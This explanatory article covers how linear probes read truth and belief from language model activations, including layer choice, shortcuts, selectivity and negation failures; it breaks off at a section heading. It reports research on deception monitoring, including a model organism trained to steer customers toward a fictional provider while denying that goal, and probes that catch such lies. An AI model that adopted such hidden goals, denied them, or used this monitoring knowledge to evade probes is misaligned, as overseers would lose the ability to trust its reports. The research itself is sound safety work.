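# Layer choice and restricted access in probes that read beliefs from language models

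## What does a belief probe read, and what would make it faithful?

A belief probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict whether the model represents a statement as true, or whether it has just written something it represents as false. To build one, researchers collect texts with known labels, run the model on them, record its activations and train the classifier to predict the labels from the recording. This does not change the model. The recording is large, and the builder chooses how much of it the classifier can use.

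People want such probes now because the reasoning that models write before they answer is becoming a less dependable guide. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems in those tests that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working, while earlier models had only reached about 6-minute problems. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

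### The residual stream

Modern language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, one common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them using the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

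Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this process as a residual stream. Each token position has a running vector. A layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Nothing gets overwritten automatically: what one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP), and both write to the stream by addition. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

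h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector. Most probes read an activation, which is the vector h_ℓ at one token position. A probe at layer 20 therefore reads the sum of what twenty layers have added, without information about which layer added what.

Within a layer, the feed-forward part processes each position separately, while attention reads the current position and all the preceding ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). Information can therefore only move forwards through the text. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the activation at "Paris" cannot encode whether the sentence is true, because it is computed without access to "France". Only the last position can draw on the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give this as their reason for reading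 the final token, which is the full stop in all their statements.

An experiment also supports this choice. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended by asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true. They ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", then copied single activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far each copy pushed the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The influential activations were in three places: the city name, the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer, and the statement's last word and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark interpreted the third group as representing whether the statement is true, and trained their probes there.

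Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in Poulis and colleagues' study, is small by current standards. It has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. If the Paris sentence breaks into eight tokens, the model produces 256 activations while processing it, or about a million numbers. The usual probe reads one of those 256 activations.

### The linear probe

Most belief probes are linear. The probe has a weight for every number in the activation, multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

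score = w · h + b

A function called the sigmoid then squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12. The weights w contain as many numbers as the activation, so they also define a direction in the same space. The product w · h measures how far the activation lies along that direction, which is why researchers speak of "truth directions". The constant b only moves the point where the probe switches from "false" to "true". Some researchers, including Poulis and colleagues, subtract the average activation from the data first and drop b.

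Two common ways to find w are logistic regression and difference-in-means. Logistic regression starts from some w and b, compares the resulting probabilities with the labels, adjusts w and b slightly to make the correct labels more probable, and repeats. Difference-in-means calculates w directly by subtracting the average activation over the false statements from the average over the true ones.

Difference-in-means and logistic regression can disagree even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark explain why with a hypothetical case, which can be illustrated with activations of just two numbers. Suppose the model represents truth along (1, 0), as +1 or −1, and an unrelated feature, such as the text's formality, along (1, 1). A statement with truth t and formality f then has the activation (t + f, f). If formality varies equally among true and false statements, it cancels in the difference between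 their averages, and difference-in-means returns a multiple of (1, 0), the direction along which the model represents truth. Its scores are noisy, though, because they also depend on formality. Given enough variation in formality, logistic regression settles on a multiple of (1, −1), which subtracts out formality and separates the statements perfectly. Logistic regression therefore classifies this data better, but does not recover the direction along which the model represents truth.

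Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the model's activations to test whether the model would then treat false statements as true. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. For probes trained on city statements, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two scores were nearly equal (0.58 and 0.55).

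### AUROC

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false statements scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The probe scores the true statement higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

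Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one, so the probe separates the two groups perfectly but in reverse. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe above gets four of the six statements right, because a true statement scores 0.4 and a false one scores 0.6. Using a probe as an alarm requires a cut-off, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that a cut-off chosen on one kind of text will suit another.

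### Shortcuts

High scores on a test set show that the activations contain something that predicts the label, but it may be a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the belief. The Paris sentence provides a good example.

A training set might contain true sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and false ones such as "The city of Paris is in Australia". A probe could classify all such sentences correctly by detecting whether the city and country are closely associated words, regardless of what the sentence claims about them. It would then fail on "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false even though the association is just as strong. The probe could also rely on how predictable the text is. For the city sentences, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B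 assigned to it.

They also trained a probe that could use only this shortcut. Its training text made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token, so the probe could learn about probability but not truth. It was accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so anyone who tested it only on those statements would have mistaken it for a truth probe. It did worse than chance on test sets where the true statements were the improbable ones.

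Shortcuts can be cruder. When Marks and Tegmark looked at activations over a statement's last word instead of its full stop, the most prominent pattern sometimes reflected only which word it was. Statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

### What counts as a belief

It is hard to say in general whether a language model believes anything, and work on probes mostly relies on a working definition. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives an unusually explicit one, which counts a model as believing a statement if any one of three kinds of evidence is present.

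In one case, the context shows the model the fact. For example, the model runs a tool that reports two failed tests, then tells the user that everything passed. Anyone with the transcript can see that this is false.

Another is that the model gives the answer when the pressure to say otherwise is gone. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models multiple-choice exam questions and kept only those that a model answered with the same letter ten times out of ten. They then added a hint pointing to a different letter. If the model switched, they took its earlier answer as the belief and the new one as a knowing falsehood. The comparison is fair only if the two prompts differ as little as possible and the neutral one contains no competing pressure.

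The remaining kind of evidence is that the model did well on a body of training text and could have done so only by absorbing the fact. Ordinary knowledge, such as the location of Paris, can qualify, and so can beliefs that researchers plant deliberately. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer enterprise customers who asked about graphics chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and to deny that it had this goal. A model with a deliberately planted belief or behaviour is called a model organism. Confirming that the planted belief took hold is a separate problem.

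Since any one kind of evidence is enough, the definition can support two opposite beliefs at once. A document in the prompt that places Paris in Italy might count as evidence for one belief while training supports the opposite. The definition also separates belief from truth, which many datasets do not. Poulis and colleagues label sums such as "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" by whether they are correct, but if the model cannot do the sum, that label doesn't measure what the model believes. Marks and Tegmark used only simple statements that their models very likely understood, so that truth could stand in for belief.

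### Faithfulness

A probe is faithful if its reading follows the model's belief when belief, output and surface features would give different readings. Sentences for which all three agree can't show whether a probe is faithful. For example, the model believes "The city of Paris is in France", would write it, and can easily predict its wording, so a probe tracking any of these would look the same.

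Testing whether a probe reads a model's beliefs or only its wording takes designed cases. If the wording changes but the belief does not, the reading should not change. If pressure makes the model assert something it does not believe, the reading should still match the belief. And if two models write the same words but hold different beliefs, the readings should differ. Hollinsworth and colleagues built an example of this last case from two model organisms that deny having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other honest. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a monitor that reads only the text has no basis for telling them apart. Their most complex probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a cut-off set on more ordinary data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This case is close to what the definition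 requires, but it is not conclusive, because training may have left other differences between the two models.

Faithfulness in this sense does not require the model to use the information the probe reads. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe might therefore track the belief by reading a trace of it that does not affect what the model does next.

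### Restricting access

Restricted access means a limit on what the probe may read, and there are three places to set one.

A builder can restrict which layers the probe reads. A probe at layer 15 can read only what the first fifteen layers have written. Hollinsworth and colleagues recorded activations at six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

A builder can also choose which token positions the probe reads, such as every token in a conversation, only those in the last exchange, or a single full stop.

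Finally, a builder can restrict the directions within an activation. The probe might receive only the activation's components along ten chosen directions, ten numbers in place of 4,096. Or the builder might remove one suspect direction v and leave the rest:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). A linear probe always uses a single direction, w. The restriction applies before fitting and limits which w fitting can find.

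A probe's capacity, as distinct from its access, is the complexity of the function it can compute from what it reads. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare a linear probe with a small neural network that has 256 hidden units and the same access, since both read the same activation. On an activation of 4,096 numbers, the linear probe has 4,097 adjustable values and the network has about a million. A high-capacity probe may compute the label itself from partial information, or memorise noise. Barez and colleagues describe one check, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

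For linear probes, the effect of limiting what the probe reads is hard to separate in practice from the effect of limiting how many weights it has, because each extra number it reads adds a weight. A linear probe that reads six layers side by side has six times as many weights as a probe that reads one. If the smaller probe transfers better to new data, the reason could be that it no longer reads something misleading, or that it has fewer weights with which to overfit.

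## Why could reading less of a model ever help?

A linear probe can ignore any number in an activation by giving it a weight of zero. A probe that reads all 4,096 numbers can therefore do anything that a probe reading ten of them can, so a restriction only removes options. Yet narrower probes sometimes transfer better. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), for example, used labels from the target data to find 8 to 15 directions on which a deception probe trained elsewhere nearly matched one trained on the target data. The restriction cannot have given the probe new information, so it must have changed which solution training found.

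### Information and depth

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a statement is equally likely to be true or false, there is one bit of uncertainty about its label, and an activation can provide at most one bit of information about it. A basic result called the data-processing inequality rules out gaining information by computing:

I(label; activation) ≥ I(label; anything computed from the activation)

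A transformer computes its layer-20 activations entirely from its layer-19 activations. Across all token positions, layer 20 therefore can't contain more information about a statement's truth than layer 19, and no layer can contain more than layer 0, the word embeddings. The same is true of information about the model's belief, because an unlimited decoder could compute every later layer from the word embeddings once the weights are fixed.

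A single position can still gain information as attention brings it in from earlier words, but only information that those positions already contained.

Later layers do not lose information about the text either. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the activations of BERT, an early language model, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, if no two sentences produce the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely give different last-token activations in standard transformers. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none with identical activations, though the closest pair in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.001 apart. In GPT-2 Small, they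 reconstructed 20-token prompts without error from the activations at one layer.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the information is still present when a probe fails. But their proof also covers models with random weights. The activations of such a model determine whether a sentence about Paris is true even though the model has learned nothing about Paris, which makes the mere presence of information less interesting.

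### Usable information

What can rise with depth is the information that a simple probe can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined this by first choosing a family V of probes, such as all linear probes. For each example, a probe's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(label | activation), is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach. Usable information is how far this falls below H_V(label), the lowest average loss without reading anything:

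I_V(activation → label) = H_V(label) − H_V(label | activation)

If V contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. With a smaller family of functions, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text, but it is useless to a reader who can't break the code.

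Negation is a smaller example. An adjective scores +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, and "not" scores −1 if it is present and +1 if it is absent. The sentiment of the phrase is the product of the two scores, so "not terrible" is positive. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe that reads the two scores gets no usable information and can do no better than give 50% every time. Once a layer has multiplied the scores and written the product to the residual stream, the same probe gets the full bit, even though the mutual information was already one bit before the multiplication.

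Usable information depends on the family of probes, so the choice of linear probes needs a reason. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) justify it in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* by arguing that a transformer's attention and output layers also read the residual stream through linear maps, so whatever they pick up must lie along consistent directions. They tested this by training a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a neural network in place of the usual linear output. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. Linear probes can therefore miss information that a model uses, although this model was a toy with an unusual output layer.

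Reading less cannot increase usable information either. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) extended the definition to several inputs and proved that adding an input never reduces usable information. But this result applies to the best probe in the family on a fixed distribution of data. Reading less can still help when a probe is trained on a limited number of examples or used on data from a different distribution.

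### Which solution training picks

A linear probe that reads 4,096 numbers can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 activations, barring special alignments among them. With only 1,500 training statements, infinitely many different probes therefore fit the data perfectly.

Such solutions can behave very differently on new data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a network learns to distinguish cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. It could learn the intended rule, or a rule that gives the right answer when that pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training photos perfectly, but the second would mislabel every photo in a new set where the pixel is always yellow.

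Their theorem shows how using fewer features can help. Suppose the true rule and the learned rule each depend on at most k of n features. Given enough training examples, every such rule that fits them will probably also do well on any test data in which the features used by either rule have the same joint distribution as in training, even if the other features change arbitrarily. A rule that uses fewer features therefore has fewer ways to fail, but only if the features it uses stay stable. The theorem does not identify which features are stable.

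The number of examples needed grows with k log n, so finding ten relevant features among thousands takes fairly few examples. However, the individual numbers in an activation need not correspond to meaningful features. Aaronson and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rules that depend on a few directions, but the number of examples can then grow in proportion to n. Learning the right direction from labels takes many more examples than starting with a known direction.

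If the benefit comes from which solution training picks, it should also be possible without removing any information. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports such a benefit from whitening, which transforms the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening can be undone, so it removes no information, yet it substantially reduced reliance on shortcuts in several benchmarks. It did so without requiring anyone to know what the shortcut was.

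### A worked example

Even with unlimited training data, restricting what a probe can read can help if the test data differ from the training data. Suppose an activation contains two features that predict whether a statement is true. The belief feature, b, averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The shortcut, s, averages +2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. Each has independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1.

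For a feature with averages ±m and unit noise, a value x shifts the log-odds of "true" by 2mx. The log-odds from both features are therefore 2b + 4s, so the best linear weights are in the ratio 1 to 2:

score = b + 2s

True statements score 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 on average and false ones −5. The variance of the score within each group is 1² + 2² = 5. For a random true statement and a random false one, the difference between their scores averages 10 and has a variance of 10. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(10/√10) = 0.999, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

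Now suppose the shortcut stops being informative and averages 0 for both groups, while the probe keeps its weights. The score averages only ±1, but the noise from the shortcut remains, and the AUROC falls to Φ(2/√10) = 0.74. If the shortcut reverses, true statements average 1 − 4 = −3 and the AUROC is 0.03. The same calculation for probes that read one feature gives:

| Probe reads | Training conditions | Shortcut uninformative | Shortcut reversed |
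|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Belief only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Shortcut only | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

Restricting the probe to the belief feature lowers accuracy in training conditions but prevents the collapse elsewhere. Restricting it to the shortcut is the worst choice under both changes, although the two restricted probes are equally simple. The benefit therefore comes entirely from which feature the restriction removes.

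Testing on held-out data from the training distribution won't identify the right restriction. A builder who used that test to choose between the one-feature probes would pick the one that reads the shortcut, which scores 0.998, over the one that reads the belief, which scores 0.92. The builder needs data on which the shortcut and the belief give different answers, or some other reason to expect the belief in a particular place in the model.

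Even a correct restriction helps only if the shortcut changes enough in the new data. If the shortcut's averages shrink from ±2 to ±m, the full probe's AUROC is Φ(2(1 + 2m)/√10). This stays above the restricted probe's 0.92 until m falls to about 0.62, so the shortcut has to lose more than two-thirds of its strength before the restricted probe is better.

### When reading more helps

Suppose instead that both features are readings of the belief, perhaps from two layers, each with averages of ±1 and unit noise. If the noises are independent, adding the readings doubles the gap between true and false statements but multiplies the noise's standard deviation by only √2, so the score rises from 0.92 for either reading alone to 0.98 for both. If the readings share the same noise, the second adds nothing and the score stays at 0.92. If the noises have a correlation of 0.5, the score is 0.95.

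This kind of averaging may be one reason to combine layers. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), a probe that predicted how many tokens a model had left to write was more accurate when it read all layers than when it read any single layer.

An input can help a probe even if it doesn't predict the label by itself. In the earlier example of an activation (t + f, f), where t is truth and f is formality, a probe can subtract the second number from the first to recover t. If t is ±1 and f is unit noise, reading only the first number lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.92. Removing every direction that seems unrelated to truth would discard the second number.

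### Control tasks and selectivity

An older debate in language research was about limiting a probe's capacity rather than its access. In 2019, researchers commonly trained probes to predict words' parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word embeddings. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether high accuracy showed that ELMo represented parts of speech or only that the probe had learned to assign them.

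Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, fixed wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's extra capacity added almost nothing on the real task but made it much better at memorising.

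Measuring selectivity also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can rely on it more. If so, the choice of layer affected how much the probe relied on this shortcut, with almost no effect on accuracy.

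One of their limits on capacity also limited access. When they restricted the linear probe to ten directions, learned during training, its accuracy was still 97.0% and its selectivity rose to 33.0. The probe could use several directions because the task has 45 possible tags. A true-or-false linear probe uses only one direction, so it can't be limited in this way.

A probe can be highly selective and still rely on a shortcut. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property, but that inference is too strong for a belief probe. In the worked example, a probe that reads only the shortcut would score about 0.5 on randomly shuffled labels and 0.998 on the real ones, so it would look highly selective. Control tasks detect memorisation, and a probe can use a shortcut that runs through the whole dataset without memorising anything.

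The assumption that only the probe can learn random tags is also questionable. If the activations encode which word is present, they already contain most of what the control task requires. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes tested, although the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way.

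A control can target a particular shortcut instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserved that shortcut but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, on average by 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. A similar control could test a belief probe if its builder suspected, for example, that it was detecting the word "not".

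### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the idea that weaker probes are more informative. They saw probing as a way to estimate how much information the activations contain about a label. An imperfect probe leaves more uncertainty about the label than necessary, so it underestimates this information, and the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding it. They also objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is an important part of knowing a language.

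Applied to inputs, the argument favours reading everything. The argument is correct if the goal is to measure how well the activations predict the label under fixed conditions. But a belief probe is meant to read the belief, and the label is only a proxy for it. In the worked example, the strongest probe scores 0.999 on the labels but fails when the shortcut changes.

Pimentel and colleagues also show experimentally that a poorer input can give better results in practice. They compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which represent words without their context. In theory BERT's activations can't contain less information, but the researchers estimated that they held more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, probes on the fastText vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, while probes on BERT left 0.36. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such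 reversals to the difficulty of extracting the information with a finite training set. Reading less can therefore help even if the test data do not change, because there are too few training examples to exploit the richer input.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring both a probe's final accuracy and the effort needed to predict the labels. If Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, the description length is the number of bits she needs to send him the labels, including the bits needed to convey the probe.

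In their simplest method, Alice sends Bob the labels without ever sending the probe itself. She sends a small first block uncompressed. They each train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If the pattern is easy to learn, the probe predicts well early on and the total message is short.

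On ELMo's word embeddings, a neural network probe was more accurate on the random control tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy gave a misleading comparison in eight, while description length ranked the tasks correctly in all ten. Using description length removes much of the need to limit a probe's capacity by hand, because the measure already counts the complexity of the rule the probe learns.

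Scoring probes by description length does not remove the need to think about access. Sending 1,000 balanced labels takes 1,000 bits with no feature to predict them from. In the worked example, leaving out the bits needed to describe the probe, this falls to about 510 with the belief feature and about 90 with the shortcut. Description length is greater for rules that are harder to learn, and here the shortcut is easier to learn than the belief feature.

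### Conditional probing and the layer-0 baseline

To measure what a later layer adds to a model's word embeddings, researchers often compare a probe on that layer with a probe on the embeddings. Subtracting one score from the other can mislead. Hewitt and colleagues describe a layer that encodes part of speech only for words whose part of speech can't be determined from the word alone. A probe on that layer would score lower than one on the embeddings, even though the layer contains information the embeddings lack.

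Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe reads the baseline B alongside the activation h, and the other reads B alongside zeros:

gain = score(B, h) − score(B, 0)

The gain measures what the activation adds and doesn't penalize it for information it has lost. With word embeddings as the baseline, part-of-speech information seemed to survive much deeper in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, than simple subtraction had suggested. The information that faded with depth was already available in the embeddings.

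In the worked example, the belief feature alone provides about 0.49 bits of usable information. With the shortcut as the baseline, it adds only about 0.04 bits, because the shortcut alone provides 0.91 and the two together provide 0.95. A feature that adds little can therefore still matter a great deal once conditions change. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recommends reporting a ceiling, the best score that the full input supports, as well as a baseline. Reporting both here would show that only 0.04 bits were left to gain.

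Conditional probing measures the information an activation adds to a baseline, but it doesn't stop a probe from using the shortcut. The probe reads both the activation and the baseline, so it has more access than before and can still rely on the baseline.

A simpler check is to run the same kind of probe at layer 0. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, did this with Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. A linear probe read the average activation over each prompt and predicted whether an adjective was positive or negative. At layer 0 it classified all 48 test prompts correctly, although none of the test adjectives had appeared in training. Words like "glorious" and "wonderful" already have similar embeddings, so the probe could succeed without any computation by the model's layers. The usual control, selectivity, did not reveal this problem, since it reached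 0.73.

Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and neither word settled the label alone. The probe scored 0.500 at layer 0, then 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73, 0.88, 0.97, 0.98 and 1.000 over the next eight layers. With only 64 test prompts, accuracy at chance would typically vary by about 0.06 either way, so the clear rise begins around layer 4. The probes with and without negation were both perfect at layer 8, but only the result with negation depended on the earlier layers. That result shows where the combined sentiment became linearly readable, though the model may have computed it earlier in another form.

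The check is easy to get wrong for belief probes because most of them read a single position, such as the full stop. At layer 0 that position contains only the embedding of a full stop, which is the same for every statement, so the baseline will score 0.5 even if individual words predict whether a statement is true. A useful baseline must read the embeddings of all the words, for example by averaging them as Leung did. For sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", this baseline should stay near chance if each city and each country appears equally often in true and false statements. If it scores well above chance, individual words do predict the answer, and a high score at a later layer may come from the same words.

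## How do accuracy and transfer change from early to late layers?

Probes on a model's first few layers can separate simple true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but only probes on deeper layers transfer well to other kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence because they trained a linear probe at every layer, while earlier studies of truth directions usually picked one or a few. They tested four instruction-tuned models, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) and Google's Gemma-2-2b (26 layers) and Gemma-2-9b (42 layers).

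Their nine tasks get harder in steps. Six concern which countries cities are in, so the knowledge required stays much the same while the number of operations on it grows. Three are arithmetic. The wrong sums are off by between 1 and 10, so a rough estimate won't expose them. Each task has between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true. In Llama-3.1-8B, the tasks fall into two groups:

| Task | Example (shortened) | Where probes become accurate |
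|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | Early to middle layers |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
| Counting two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers |
| Counting five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Late layers |
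| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: … | Late layers |
| Arithmetic with one, two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers |

Counting two cities behaves like the easy tasks, probably because the model can check the two cities separately without keeping a count.

### Reversal on negated statements

Probes trained on single facts are nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards when the test statements are of the same kind. When Poulis and colleagues tested them on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they ranked nearly all false statements above true ones. But probes from the middle layers transfer well to negated statements.

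Researchers knew that probes can fail on negated statements before anyone had traced the failure through the layers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small neural networks on activations from true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and companies, and tested each network on a topic it had not seen. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA-30b. The rebuilt probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a shortcut.

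Marks and Tegmark suggested that this shortcut might be the close association between words such as "Beijing" and "China". If +1 stands for a true statement or a matching city and country, and −1 for the opposite, the four possible kinds of city statement look like this:

| Statement | Truth | City and country match |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 |
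| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |

The columns have the same values in the first two rows and opposite values in the last two, so a probe that had learned to detect matches would get every negated statement wrong, as happens in layers 4 to 10.

The early-layer probe therefore picks up a real signal, which may well be the model's association between Paris and France. That association is a kind of knowledge, but the probe misses the effect of "not", so it doesn't measure whether the model treats the whole statement as true.

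### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failure with two directions in the activations. A general truth direction, G, separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. A polarity-sensitive direction, P, separates them too, but flips when the statement is negated. ("Polarity" means whether a statement is affirmative or negated.) Leaving out noise, and with t as +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, the account amounts to:

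affirmative statement: h = average + t(G + P)

negated statement: h = average + t(G − P)

The polarity direction, P, follows the product of truth and polarity, which for city statements is shown in the right-hand column of the table above. Its name is slightly misleading, because a direction that tracked only the word "not" could not separate true from false statements in either group.

A short calculation shows when a probe will reverse. Suppose G and P are at right angles. Difference-in-means on affirmative statements then finds the direction G + P. Once the average is subtracted, a negated statement scores:

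(G + P) · t(G − P) = t(|G|² − |P|²)

If P is longer than G, the probe gives true negated statements negative scores and false ones positive scores, so it classifies them backwards. If P and G are the same length, the probe performs at chance on negated statements, and if G is longer, it classifies them correctly.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity direction explains about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, they explain about 0.33 each. By layer 16, the general direction explains more, and the polarity direction's share is falling. If these shares stand in for the squared lengths, the calculation predicts a reversed probe at layer 7, a useless one around layer 12 and a working one after that. This matches the observed transfer only approximately, because Poulis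 and colleagues trained their probes by logistic regression and the two directions may not be exactly at right angles.

The same formula also predicts the angle between the direction that separates true from false affirmative statements and the direction that does so for negated statements. The angle should be more than 90 degrees while P is larger than G, exactly 90 when they are equal, and less than 90 once G is larger. Marks and Tegmark had seen much the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles further on, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark proposed that the model first computes something like close association and later a more abstract concept closer to truth.

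The two-dimensional account rests on an analysis of layer 12, where the two directions happen to be equally strong. According to Poulis and colleagues, Bürger and colleagues had observed the model in the middle of a transition, and the two-dimensional pattern is not a universal property of how models represent truth. The account can still be a correct description of layer 12. *Truth is Universal* reports the pattern in models from several families, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B, but the layer-by-layer variance shares come from Llama-3.1-8B alone. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, which makes it more likely that the transition is common, though they saw it in plots and didn't measure variance shares.

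G may also not be a single feature. In a discussion of the work, a reader asked whether it might combine narrower features that would diverge on, say, French text. Bürger replied that the researchers couldn't rule this out, but that the direction had generalized to new topics, new types of statement and realistic lies.

### Reading deeper or training on negations

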